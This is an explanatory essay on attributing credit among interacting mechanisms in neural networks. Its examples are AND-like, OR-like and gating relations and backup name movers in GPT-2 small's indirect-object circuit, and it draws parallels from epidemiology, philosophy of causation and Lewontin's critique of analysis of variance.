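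Frakt, Jha and Glied (2020), in *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions*, take a similar view. They accept such weights for ranking if users acknowledge that they are value judgements, but don't accept them as evidence about causes or as a guide to policy. They point out that if the factors have to sum to 100% and the interaction has no entry of its own, the estimate for one factor or the other has to include it. Analysts who report estimates this way are making the choice of λ described in the first section without telling the reader.

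Another solution is to assign the percentages to combinations of causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights", which divide cases among classes of sufficient causes. The weights sum to 100% because each case is counted only once. If smoking and drinking never compete or protect, the 12 cases in the earlier example divide into 50% that need both, 25% that need smoking but not drinking, 17% that need drinking but not smoking, and 8% that need neither. None of these percentages is the share of smoking.

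### The heads that detect the repeated name

Parts of the IOI circuit are close to the pure case. The S-inhibition heads rely on nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads to detect the repeated name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these nine detecting heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts and ranked them among all 144 heads in the network:

| Head | Group | Added effect | Rank | Removal effect | Rank |
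|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 |
| L6H9 | Induction | 0.001 | 52 | 0.443 | 8 |
| L5H9 | Induction | 0.006 | 32 | 0.380 | 9 |
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | −0.142 | 139 | 0.181 | 14 |
| L0H10 | Duplicate-token | −0.012 | 129 | 0.172 | 16 |
| L5H8 | Induction | 0.001 | 59 | 0.106 | 22 |
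| L2H2 | Previous-token | −0.008 | 123 | 0.059 | 26 |

Eight of the nine added effects are within about 0.02 of zero, and the other head, L0H1, pushes slightly towards the wrong name. The removal effects are all positive, each at least seven times its 95% margin. All nine heads rank in the top 26 by removal effect, but only L5H5 does by added effect. The circuit has 26 heads, so a researcher who tried to recover it by picking the 26 heads with the largest added effects would miss most of the part that detects the repeated name. The S-inhibition head L8H6 drops further between the two rankings than any of the nine, from first of all 144 heads by removal effect to 133rd by added effect.

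The added effects are small because the reference prompt has three unrelated names, so, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, there is no repeated name for these heads to help detect. It probably also matters that neither "Mary" nor "John" is in the prompt. Restoring an induction head's normal output may signal that the name in a certain position is a repeat, and the name movers may then attend less to that position. But neither name is there to be copied, so this does little to raise the score of one over the other. The name mover L9H9 has the largest added effect in the network, 2.58, because its normal output already carries the right name.

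These effects describe how each head interacts with everything that bypasses it. To find out which heads need each other, the same study also switched off heads in pairs. Pairing the four S-inhibition heads with the nine detecting heads gives 36 combinations, and all 36 are AND-like. The interaction terms range from 0.004 to 0.503, and every 95% interval excludes zero. (The paper reports them as negative because it defines the term on ablations.)

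The largest interaction is between L8H6 and L5H5. Switching off L8H6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.214, and switching off L5H5 alone lowers it by 1.082, which sum to 2.296. Switching off both lowers it by only 1.793, so the effect of switching off L5H5 falls from 1.082 to 0.579 once L8H6 is off. The smallest interaction, between L7H3 and L2H2, is statistically distinguishable from zero but trivial compared with the task's mean logit difference of 3.56.

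L5H5 still matters without L8H6 because the other three S-inhibition heads are on. Its interaction terms with all four sum to 1.013, close to its removal effect. For all nine detecting heads, the 36 interaction terms sum to 3.49, and the removal effects sum to 3.42. This is roughly what one would expect if nearly all of the useful information from the detecting heads passed through the S-inhibition heads, but the agreement is only suggestive because these sums leave out interactions among three or more heads.

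### Why a chain behaves like an AND

Suppose A writes a signal of 1 when active and 0 in its reference state, and B multiplies this signal by 10 and adds the result to the output. The output is 10 when both are active. It is 0 if A is off, because B multiplies zero, and also if B is off, because A's signal doesn't reach the output. The four outputs are therefore 10, 0, 0 and 0, which is the pure AND pattern.

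A and B interact even though each step in this chain is linear. This is consistent with the earlier result that linear later layers produce no interaction, because that result was about a component and the information that bypasses it. Here the researcher also replaces B's output, which cuts A's only path to the answer.

Now suppose that A also adds 3 directly to the output, and B adds 2 whatever A does. Y11 is 15, Y10 is 3, Y01 is 2 and Y00 is 0. The interaction term is 10, which is the amount that passes through both mechanisms and so belongs to neither alone. A's removal effect is 13 and B's is 12. They sum to 25, more than the total output of 15, because both include the 10. The 21 joint cancer cases were counted twice in the same way, towards both smoking and asbestos.

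The double counting grows with the number of stages. In a chain of five mechanisms with no other route to the output, each has a removal effect of 100%, so the sum is 500%. The number of stages depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries. Treating B as two successive mechanisms raises the sum from 200% to 300%. If the researcher divides the credit evenly, A's share falls from a half to a third, although the network is the same.

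A acting before B makes no difference. Rothman and Greenland describe a person with permanently damaged balance from a head injury who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice interact even though they are years apart, because both were necessary for the fracture. They also note that people tend to think of a light switch as the cause of the light, and forget the wiring and power supply, because the switch acts last. Direct logit attribution similarly credits the name movers with writing the right name, even where they would have copied the wrong one without the S-inhibition heads.

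To see the AND pattern in a chain, the researcher has to hold B in its reference state while A is active. Ordinary denoising of A lets B recompute from A's restored activation, so in the simple chain the whole output of 10 returns and A scores 100%. The near-zero added effects of the detecting heads therefore reflect both the chain and the dependence on other information in the prompt, such as the names.

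In a transformer, each component can also send information past the next one, so two components are rarely related only as links in a chain. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this on prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. In their 2023 analysis of this task, Hanna, Liu and Variengien described the early MLP blocks as a chain in which each block relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. The interaction terms between MLP0 and the next three blocks are positive, as expected in a chain, at 0.29 to 0.39, and the term between MLP1 and MLP3 is slightly positive, at 0.04. But the term between MLP2 and MLP3 is −0.13, even though MLP2 feeds MLP3, because the two blocks also perform some of the same functions.

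## Mechanisms that can replace each other

Two mechanisms are OR-like if their interaction term is negative because either can do much of the work alone. In the pure case, the output is 1 unless both are off:

| | B active | B in reference state |
|---|---|---|
| A active | Y11 = 1 | Y10 = 1 |
| A in reference state | Y01 = 1 | Y00 = 0 |

The total effect is 1 and the interaction term is −1. Switching A on while B is off produces the whole effect, so A's added effect is 100% of the total. Switching A off while B is on changes nothing, so A's removal effect is 0%. The same holds for B, so the two shares sum to 200% when measured by addition and 0% when measured by removal. If a researcher switches the mechanisms on one after the other, the first produces the whole effect and the second adds nothing.

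If either A or B is enough for the behaviour to succeed, the behaviour fails only when both are off. An OR for success is therefore an AND for failure, so the double counting occurs in the added effects rather than in the removal effects, as it did in the AND pattern.

In practice, mechanisms usually overlap only partially. In GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a later year, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that switching off MLP1 lowers the score of the right years, relative to the wrong ones, by 0.374, and switching off MLP2 lowers it by 0.517. Switching off both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the 0.891 the separate effects add up to, so the interaction term is −0.216. Switching off MLP1 alone accounts for 34% of the 1.107, and switching off MLP2 alone accounts for 47%. If both are off, restoring MLP1 alone recovers 53%, and restoring MLP2 alone recovers 66%. A researcher who only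 switched the blocks off one at a time would therefore underestimate their combined effect.

Two mechanisms can have a negative interaction term without being OR-like. In the IOI circuit, every pair of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover has a negative term, but neither head could replace the other, because S-inhibition heads help the task and negative name movers hurt it.

### Holmes, Watson and Moriarty

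Removing A can leave the output unchanged for two reasons. B may be producing the same effect at the same time, or B may be idle and take over only when A fails. Philosophers call the first case overdetermination and the second preemption. In an example of preemption from Sober's 1988 paper, Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson also has a revolver and would have fired if Holmes had not.

In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) defines the efficacy of a cause as the outcome with it minus the outcome under a specified alternative. Let death be 1 and survival 0. The efficacy of Holmes's shot is 1 − 0 = 1 if the alternative is that neither man fires, and 1 − 1 = 0 if the alternative is that Watson fires instead. Northcott concludes that the "importance" of the shot has one meaning here and that the two values differ because the alternatives differ. He acknowledges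 that the alternative in which neither man fires is an unusual reading of "if Holmes had not fired", because in the story Watson would then have fired.

In a four-run table of the story, Watson counts as active if he is present with his revolver, whether or not he fires, just as a mechanism in a network conventionally counts as active when the researcher doesn't intervene on it. Moriarty dies if at least one of the men is present and survives if neither is, which gives the pure OR table. But the table would be the same if both men had fired at once and each bullet had been fatal, so we can't tell from the four outputs whether a mechanism is a dormant backup or duplicates the work all along.

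A fifth run, with A switched off but B held to what it did in the intact run, does distinguish them. The output is 0 if Watson was holding his fire, because he continues to hold it and Moriarty lives, and 1 if Watson was firing too, because Moriarty still dies. In a network, a researcher can record B's output in the intact run and then freeze it at that value while switching A off.

### Does a dormant backup deserve a share?

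The natural answer is no, because Watson did nothing. An explanation of how the intact model gets from prompt to answer can leave out a backup that isn't contributing. With B frozen in its idle state, removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0, so A has 100% of the effect and B has 0%. On this view, A's removal effect of 0% is misleading because it includes B's response to the removal.

One argument for giving the backup a share is that the percentages divide the total effect, Y11 − Y00, which is the loss from switching off both mechanisms. Switching off only A loses nothing, so this loss depends on the backup being off too. The four outputs are also symmetrical in A and B, as in the pure AND case, so they give no reason to score the two differently. An engineer who wants to delete the behaviour also has to treat A and B alike, because deleting only one is not enough.

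These answers use different baselines. To explain what the intact model does on a prompt, we should compare the intact run with the run in which A is off and B is frozen. A perfectly dormant backup then gets no credit. If we want to explain why the behaviour survives damage, we should compare with Y00 instead, and the backup matters as much as A. It would be a mistake to describe the idle backup's 0% as its share of Y11 − Y00.

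### Self-repair in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup name movers by switching off the three name movers and looking for other heads that affected the answer. McGrath and colleagues (2023) studied how networks compensate for the loss of a component more generally, and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that this self-repair has other sources besides backup heads. Removing a component changes the scale of the residual stream, so the normalisation step can amplify what remains. Later components that normally erase part of a signal may also erase less of it.

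The most detailed measurements of the IOI backups come from Gong and colleagues. They used zero ablation on four samples of 96 prompts, where the intact network's mean logit difference was 2.57. Switching off the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, and switching off the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Switching off all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 that their eleven separate effects add up to. These results fill in all four runs:

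| | Backups active | Backups off |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers active | 2.57 | 2.27 |
| Name movers off | 2.29 | 1.27 |

The interaction term is −0.72, and the shares of the 1.30 depend heavily on the test:

| | Removal effect | Share | Added effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 22% | 1.00 | 77% |
| Backups | 0.30 | 23% | 1.02 | 78% |

The removal shares sum to 45% and the added shares to 155%. The two groups are about equally important on both tests, but direct logit attribution on the intact network shows that the name movers contribute 2.52 to the logit difference and the backups only 0.57. The dispute over Watson has the same structure, since the name movers make most of the direct contribution but removing them has no more effect than removing the backups.

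Removing the name movers raises the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rises by a similar amount, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the eight backups supply only about half of the compensation from attention heads. Some of the rest probably comes from the negative name movers lowering the logit difference less than before. Even with all eleven name movers and backups off, the logit difference is still about half its normal value, so these two groups are not the whole mechanism.

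Gong and colleagues also ran the equivalent of the fifth run. With the name movers off, they froze the backups at their outputs from the intact network, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. If the backups had been completely dormant, freezing them would have been as bad as switching them off, which gives 1.27. If they had been doing the same work all along, freezing them would have changed nothing. The result is in between. Of the backups' added effect of 1.02, about 0.57 depends on their response to losing the name movers, and about 0.45 comes from what they write anyway. (The split is approximate, since the freezing applied only at the last position in the prompt.)

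The backups also respond gradually, unlike Watson, who either fires or doesn't. The average effect of removing a backup is 0.046 when none of the name movers are off, and it rises to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 when one, two and three are off. Scaling down the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time has a similar effect.

### Searching for backups

Conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues' method, starts from a known mechanism, such as the three name movers. It measures the effect of switching off each of the other 141 heads, once in the intact network and once with the name movers off, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A head with the same effect in both cases scores zero, however large that effect is. The size of an effect is the squared change in the scores of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives them, so researchers don't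 need to specify the right answer.

They tested the method by checking how highly it ranks the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups. They scored it with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of switching off the head in the intact network | 0.603 |
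| Best attribution score from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of switching off the head with the name movers off | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states, not from looking at the damaged network alone. Even so, the ranking puts only four of the eight backups in the top eight places and six in the top 20.

The growth also depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the network is damaged. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage caused by removing them, and in how far their removal moved the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40. Normalisation does not explain the result either. Holding the scaling factors at their values in the intact network raised the ROC-AUC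 to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

### Why scores from the intact network can miss a backup

The paper also proves that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact network. Let q be 1 if the primary mechanism is on and 0 if it is off. Let b be the backup's activation, which is 1 unless a researcher switches the backup off. Leaving out constants, the output is

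q + (1 − q) × b.

A second component, n, also has an activation of 1, but the output does not depend on it. In the intact network q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Removing the backup therefore has no effect, and the gradient of the output with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. The removal effect and gradient are also zero for n, so any score computed only from activation, gradient and removal effect must be the same for both components.

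If the primary is off, the output equals b, so switching off the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0, while switching off n still does nothing. The formula expands to q + b − qb, which is the pure OR with its interaction term of −1. With several primary components, the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all the interaction terms linking it to them, with the sign adjusted for ablation. Conditional co-ablation obtains this sum without measuring each term.

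In this construction, the backup is active all along but does not affect the output until the primary fails, so it is more like a second gunman than like Watson. The argument also works for a Watson-like backup that is inactive until q falls to 0, provided that n is also inactive in the intact network.

The proof shows that such a backup is possible, not that real ones are this well hidden, and it covers only information about each component by itself. Heads can also be ranked, without switching anything off, by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers from prompt to prompt. This ranking has a ROC-AUC of 0.93, nearly as good as conditional co-ablation at recovering the labels, although the heads it selects match the backups less well when Gong and colleagues remove them. So the intact network contains evidence about these backups, but scoring each head separately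 captures it poorly.

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In GPT-2 small, growth correlated positively with how much repair each head carried in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the ten heads that the method selected, along with four induction heads, did more damage than removing ten random heads. But a gradient score from the intact network did about as well. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.9 times that of random heads for the gradient score and 6.7 times for conditional co-ablation. Conditional co-ablation therefore did not show the clear advantage over intact-network scores that it had on the IOI task.

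### Do the backups replace the name movers?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how each backup interacts with the three name movers and got a surprising result. Wang and colleagues had described four of the eight backups as behaving like name movers, and one would expect these four to be the best replacements. Three of them hardly interact with the name movers at all:

| Backup head | Behaves like a name mover | Removal effect, name movers on | Removal effect, name movers off | Interaction term |
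|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Yes | 0.113 | 0.098 | 0.015 |
| L10H1 | Yes | 0.110 | 0.127 | −0.017 |
| L9H0 | Yes | −0.024 | −0.015 | −0.009 |
| L10H6 | Yes | 0.177 | 0.274 | −0.097 |
| L9H7 | No | 0.336 | 0.364 | −0.028 |
| L11H9 | No | 0.045 | 0.111 | −0.066 |
| L10H2 | No | 0.052 | 0.312 | −0.260 |
| L11H2 | No | −0.359 | 0.237 | −0.596 |

For the backups as a group, these results agree with those of Gong and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. The eight interaction terms sum to −1.06, so switching off the name movers makes the backups considerably more important in this experiment too. But the change is very uneven. L10H2 and L11H2 account for 81% of the sum, and L11H2 was hurting performance on the task before the name movers were switched off. The averages that Gong and colleagues report for the eight heads would hide this kind of unevenness.

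The labels are one source of the confusion. Wang and colleagues labeled a head a backup if its effect on the logit difference exceeded a threshold with the name movers turned off, even if that effect had not grown. L10H10, for example, raises the logit difference by about 0.1 whether the name movers are on or off, so it can count as a backup without replacing anything. A ROC-AUC of 0.941 measures agreement with these labels, so it is not direct evidence that each of the eight heads is a replacement.

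The studies also measure different outputs. The interaction terms in the table concern only the logit difference between the two names, whereas conditional co-ablation responds to any change in the distribution over next tokens. For each of the eight backups, Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of the effect's squared size lay in the direction that separates the two names. A head's influence could therefore grow a lot by their measure and hardly change the logit difference. This is probably the main reason the method can rank a head highly when its interaction on the logit difference is close to zero.

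The interventions also differ. Gong and colleagues normally replaced a head's output with zeros, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced it with the head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names. The choice of replacement may not matter much, since conditional co-ablation did slightly better with average, randomly drawn and artificial noise activations (0.961 to 0.974) than with zeros. But these activations all came from or imitated ordinary IOI prompts, so none of them reproduces the three-name replacement.

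Finally, testing backups one at a time can hide redundancy among them. Suppose the output is 1 if any of A, B or C is active. While C is on, switching off A, B or both changes nothing, so the interaction between A and B is zero, but it is −1 when C is off. Similarly, L10H10 might be able to replace the name movers but show no interaction with them because the other seven backups are on. The figures from Gong and colleagues show some sign of this. Switching off the name movers raises the effect of removing all eight backups together by 0.72, but raises the sum of their separate effects by only about 0.45.

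Both studies observed self-repair, so the disagreement doesn't cast doubt on it. But it does show that we can't conclude a head is OR-like with the name movers just because it is labeled "backup" or resembles them. To settle the question for the four name-mover-like heads, researchers could switch off every combination of them, with the name movers on and off, and measure the logit difference under both kinds of ablation. If they treated the name movers as one mechanism, this would take only 32 runs per prompt for each kind of ablation.

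### Telling AND from OR

Heimersheim and Nanda gave a practical rule in 2024, which is that noising reveals AND relations and denoising reveals OR relations. It follows from the pure tables, since noising measures removal effects and denoising measures added effects:

| Relation | Noising score of each mechanism | Denoising score of each mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pure AND | 100% | 0% |
| Pure OR | 0% | 100% |
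| Additive, with equal effects | 50% | 50% |

Comparing a component's added and removal effects doesn't show which other components it interacts with. L10H10 has an added effect of 0.481 and a removal effect of 0.113, which looks like redundancy, but the table of backups shows that this redundancy is not with the name movers. The gap is larger for the name mover L9H9, which has an added effect of 2.58 but a removal effect of only 0.29, ranking twelfth among the 144 heads. Its interaction with the rest of the network is therefore −2.28, while its pairwise interactions with the eight backups sum to only −0.32. Most of the apparent redundancy must therefore involve something other than those pairs.

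*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to whole circuits. It sorts the connections that feed each component into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them.

They point out that most methods for finding circuits use only noising and so miss parts of OR gates. One such method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and leaves the unimportant ones switched off. Suppose A and B are interchangeable inputs. If ACDC tests A first, switching it off changes nothing, so A stays off. Switching off B now matters, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. Another method, EAP, estimates each connection's effect from gradients without removing the others first, so it finds neither. Denoising similarly misses parts of AND gates.

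Chen and colleagues therefore run each method once with noising and once with denoising, keeping about the same number of connections each time. They classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

To check the classification, they removed one or two connections of the same type from a component in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. They chose the connections at random and repeated this 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one changed it little. For ADDER gates, removing two changed it much more than removing one.

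The definitions predict this, but the classification guarantees some of it. A connection is classified as OR partly because it did not appear important under noising, so removing it alone should have little effect. Comparing the removal of one AND connection with the removal of two is more informative, because a large effect from removing one does not determine the effect of also removing a second.

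Running both procedures also made the circuits more consistent. On the IOI task, when a method called EdgePruning was used to find circuits of 1,000 connections, circuits from different random starts differed in about 90 fewer connections, on average, than with noising alone. This fits the idea that noising selects arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. Such arbitrary selection may also partly explain why Li and Subramani found so little overlap between circuits for the same task.

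In the IOI circuits that ACDC found, AND gates typically combined heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function. ADDER gates tended to combine two functions from different layers. This pattern makes sense because different steps of a computation may all be necessary, while two heads that do the same thing may be interchangeable. But it doesn't always hold, since three of the name-mover-like backups do the same kind of work as the name movers and show almost no interaction with them.

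The three categories are limited because they reduce a matter of degree to a choice of label. In this report's first example, A's added effect was 2 and its removal effect 6, while B's were 4 and 8. If a method keeps only mechanisms with an effect of at least 3, noising finds both but denoising finds only B. A therefore counts as AND and B as ADDER, even though they have the same interaction with each other. With a cutoff of 1, both would count as ADDER.

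The proportions of the gates also depend on the search method. Chen and colleagues found that greedy search, which ACDC uses, gives nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while methods that learn which connections to keep, such as EdgePruning, give many more ADDER connections. They attribute this to these methods scoring each connection separately, which puts AND and OR gates with several inputs at a disadvantage. A finding that a third of a circuit's connections belong to OR gates would therefore depend on the search method as much as on the network.

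## Mechanisms that switch others on or off

Some mechanisms matter mainly because they affect other mechanisms. In gating, one mechanism or input feature determines whether, or in which direction, another mechanism affects the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite an example from a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection in younger people and lower it in older people, so its average effect would depend on the participants' ages.

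### A selector between two mechanisms

The simplest gate is a selector, s, that chooses which of two mechanisms controls the output:

Y = sA + (1 − s)B.

Here A and B are the amounts that the two mechanisms contribute, which are zero in their reference states. The output is A if s = 1 and B if s = 0. Multiplying out gives

Y = B + sA − sB.

Two of these terms multiply a mechanism by the selector, but none multiplies A by B. So A and B each interact with s but not with each other. Suppose each contributes 10 when active:

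| | s = 1 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B active | 10 | 10 |
| Only A active | 10 | 0 |
| Only B active | 0 | 10 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a four-run table with an interaction term of zero (10 − 10 − 0 + 0 on the left and 10 − 0 − 10 + 0 on the right). So once s is fixed, the shares are exact and don't depend on the order of testing. A has 100% of the effect if s = 1, and B has 100% if s = 0.

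If B is off, s and A form the pure AND pattern, since the output is 10 only when A is active and s = 1. A gate differs from an AND when B is on. In an AND, switching off either mechanism ends the behaviour, but moving the selector from 1 to 0 replaces A's contribution with B's, so the output stays at 10. A researcher who tested the selector in the intact network would see no change in the output, even though the selector determines which mechanism the output depends on.

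The interaction term between s and B is −10, but s and B are not OR-like, because setting s to 1 only stops B from affecting the output and can't produce B's effect itself.

This assumes that s stays the same when a researcher switches off A or B. That assumption fails for the earlier hidden-backup formula, q + (1 − q) × b, which is a selector with s = q and A = 1. The primary mechanism is also the selector there, so switching it off brings in the backup, which is why those two mechanisms do interact.

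### Shares of inputs and shares within an input

Now suppose s = 1 on 70% of inputs and s = 0 on the rest. Switching off A lowers the output by 10 when s = 1 and by 0 otherwise, an average of 7. Switching off B lowers it by an average of 3. The total effect is 10, so A accounts for 70% of it on average.

But on any single input, A's share is either 100% or 0%. The 70% is the fraction of inputs that select A. On a new dataset where s = 1 for only 20% of inputs, the figure would fall to 20%, even though the network is unchanged.

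A different network could have the same average effects if its selector takes values between 0 and 1, as when an attention head divides its attention between two positions. If s = 0.7 on every input, A contributes 7 and B contributes 3, so A's share is 70% on each input. Only the results for individual inputs distinguish the two networks.

A mechanism's share of the average effect can also differ from the fraction of inputs on which it is selected. Suppose A contributes 10 when selected and B contributes 5. If s = 1 selects A on 70% of inputs and B is selected on the rest, their average effects are 7 and 1.5, so A's share is 82%.

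Testing for additivity won't reveal this problem, because A and B don't interact on any input. The case meets every earlier condition for a useful percentage except that the shares should be roughly the same across inputs.

### Alternative causes and causes that act together

Lewontin drew a similar distinction in genetics. Geneticists sometimes want to know whether a person's disorder comes from two copies of a rare gene or from many common genes of small effect acting together with the environment. This is useful to know because the risk to a couple's future children differs between the two cases. If 70% of patients have the rare-gene form, that doesn't mean the rare gene causes 70% of each patient's disorder.

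The other problem is to divide a single outcome among the causes that jointly produced it. Lewontin thought this was impossible when the causes interact. He blamed the confusion in the early debate over nature and nurture on mixing up the two problems. People assumed that a trait could come from either genes or environment, when every trait comes from both.

If the selector s is always 0 or 1, "A accounts for 70%" is a statement about alternative causes, and it is reasonable if it means that A produces the output on 70% of inputs. Even on those inputs, the output also depends on s being 1, so A is not the only cause. Lewontin makes the same point about the rare-gene disorder, which still needs an environment in which to develop. The contrast in his example is between two kinds of genetic cause, not between genes and environment.

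### Reaction norms

Biologists who accept that nobody can divide one plant's height between genes and environment often divide the variation in a population instead. The usual method, analysis of variance, splits the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into parts for differences between genotypes, differences between environments, and the interaction of genotype and environment.

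Lewontin argued that this answers a different question and that the answer holds only for the population studied. He thought we should want to know the norm of reaction, which is the trait that each genotype would produce in each environment. On a graph of trait against environment, each genotype has its own line. If the lines are parallel, the effects are additive. If two lines cross, the genotype with the higher trait value in one environment has the lower value in another.

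In one of his graphs, two genotypes both grow taller as the temperature rises, but their lines cross. He gave no numbers, so the following heights are invented to fit:

| | Cool | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype G1 | 6 | 8 |
| Genotype G2 | 2 | 12 |

Replacing G1 with G2 lowers the height by 4 in the cool and raises it by 4 in the warm, so the interaction term is 8. If the two genotypes are equally common, the analysis of variance gives these shares:

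| Plants in each environment | Genotype | Environment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cool, 50% warm | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| 95% cool, 5% warm | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| 5% cool, 95% warm | 57% | 30% | 13% |

The share for genotype goes from 0% to 57% without any change in how the plants grow. G1 is usually taller in one of the last two populations and G2 in the other, but their rows are identical because squaring the differences removes their sign.

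The interaction also looks much smaller when most plants live in the same environment. This was part of Lewontin's reply to people who justify assuming additivity by the small interaction in their data. A population that covers a narrow range of conditions will often show little interaction, even if the interaction is large under other conditions. A narrow set of prompts could mislead a researcher in the same way.

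The shares also do not predict how the variance would change if a source of variation disappeared. In the evenly divided population, the variance is 13 and genotype's share of it is 0%. Yet the variance would fall to 1 if every plant were G1 and rise to 25 if every plant were G2.

Crossing lines are common in real organisms. Lewontin redrew data from Dobzhansky and Spassky on how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. A few chromosomes led to poor survival at every temperature, but most of the lines varied a good deal and many crossed.

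He thought it impossible to measure reaction norms for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in several environments. Researchers who study neural networks, however, can run the same prompt with a mechanism on and off, and repeat this in as many states of the other mechanisms as their compute allows.

### Placing a single case in a population

Even if variance shares are local, they might still help with a single case. In his 1988 paper, Sober suggested a way to do this, at least as Northcott reads him. To ask whether Jane's height is due more to her genes or to her upbringing, we imagine the heights she would have had with other genes and other upbringings, put them in a table, and run an analysis of variance on the table. If upbringing explains more of the variation, it counts as the more important cause of her height. (A referee of Northcott's paper disagreed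 with this reading and thought that Sober meant to fill the table with data on actual people.)

Northcott objects that the method takes account of combinations that have nothing to do with the case. In his example, a farmer can afford either a new greenhouse or a new strain of plant, but not both. The yields are:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old plants | 4 | 6 |
| New plants | 8 | 2 |

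The farmer should buy the new plants, which raise the yield by 4, rather than the new greenhouse, which raises it by only 2. But the analysis of variance ranks the greenhouse first, because the average yields for the two greenhouses are 6 and 4, and gives the plants no importance, because the average yield is 5 for both kinds. This happens because the averages include the low yield in the bottom right corner of the table, where the new plants are in the new greenhouse, even though the farmer would never choose that combination.

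In the terms used for mechanisms, the analysis of variance averages a cause's added effect and its removal effect. These are 4 and −4 for the plants, which average to 0, and 2 and −6 for the greenhouse, which average to −2. Northcott says that the method must advise the farmer to buy the greenhouse. This slightly overstates the problem, because the negative average means that the new greenhouse lowers the yield, but the ranking is still useless to this farmer.

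Another of his examples has no interaction. Three strains of corn grow to average heights of 105, 110 and 115 cm, and three fertilisers produce averages of 80, 110 and 140 cm. Fertiliser explains 97% of the variation. But suppose a farmer who now uses all of them equally can either switch entirely to the best strain or make a small shift towards the best fertiliser. Switching strains is the better choice, because it adds 5 cm on average and the small shift in fertiliser adds 3 cm. The share of variation a factor explains depends on the alternatives in the data, which may differ from those the farmer can choose between.

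The same limitation would apply to explaining a network's behaviour by how its output varies across prompts. A head that adds 5 to the right answer on every prompt explains none of that variation, even if the model would always fail without it.

### When a share of variance has a causal meaning

Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, defend a limited causal reading of variance shares. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance attributed to genotype. They argue that it measures how much the variance would fall if an intervention removed the genetic differences, provided that the effects of genes and environment are additive and that neither genes nor environment influences the other.

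In their additive example, plants of one genotype grow to 5, 10 and 15 units in three environments, and plants of the other grow to 15, 20 and 25. The heritability is 60%. Giving every plant the same genotype, whichever it is, lowers the variance by 60%, so the heritability correctly predicts the result of an intervention.

They then replace the second set of heights with 27, 20 and 13, so that the lines cross. Giving every plant the same genotype now lowers the variance by either 66.4% or 34.2%, depending on the genotype, and the heritability of 50.3% is only the average of the two. In the 1930s, the biologist Lancelot Hogben raised this problem with Ronald Fisher, who had introduced the analysis of variance. Fisher eventually accepted that the method accounts for only additive effects.

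Lu and Bourrat are less troubled than Lewontin by the dependence on a population. They think it is legitimate to ask which of the differences that exist in a population explain its variation, as long as nobody treats the answer as a general fact about genes. This seems right, and it applies to the selector too. "A accounts for 70%" is a good statement about a network and a particular set of inputs, but it is misleading as a statement about the network alone.

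Their defence shows that a share of variance can have a causal meaning when causes are additive, which is also the case in which Lewontin thought the analysis of variance worked. It doesn't justify assigning percentages to interacting causes.

### Heads that are harmful only in some conditions

The effects of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, L10H7 and L11H10, depend strongly on other heads. In the intact network, their removal effects are −1.25 and −0.83, so switching off either one improves performance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that switching off the S-inhibition head L8H6 roughly halves these effects, to −0.62 and −0.41.

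This makes sense given what the heads do. If the S-inhibition heads affect the negative name movers as they do the name movers, they steer their attention towards the right name, which is the worst one to suppress. Without L8H6, the negative name movers probably divide their attention more evenly and lower both names' scores, which shrinks the difference between them less.

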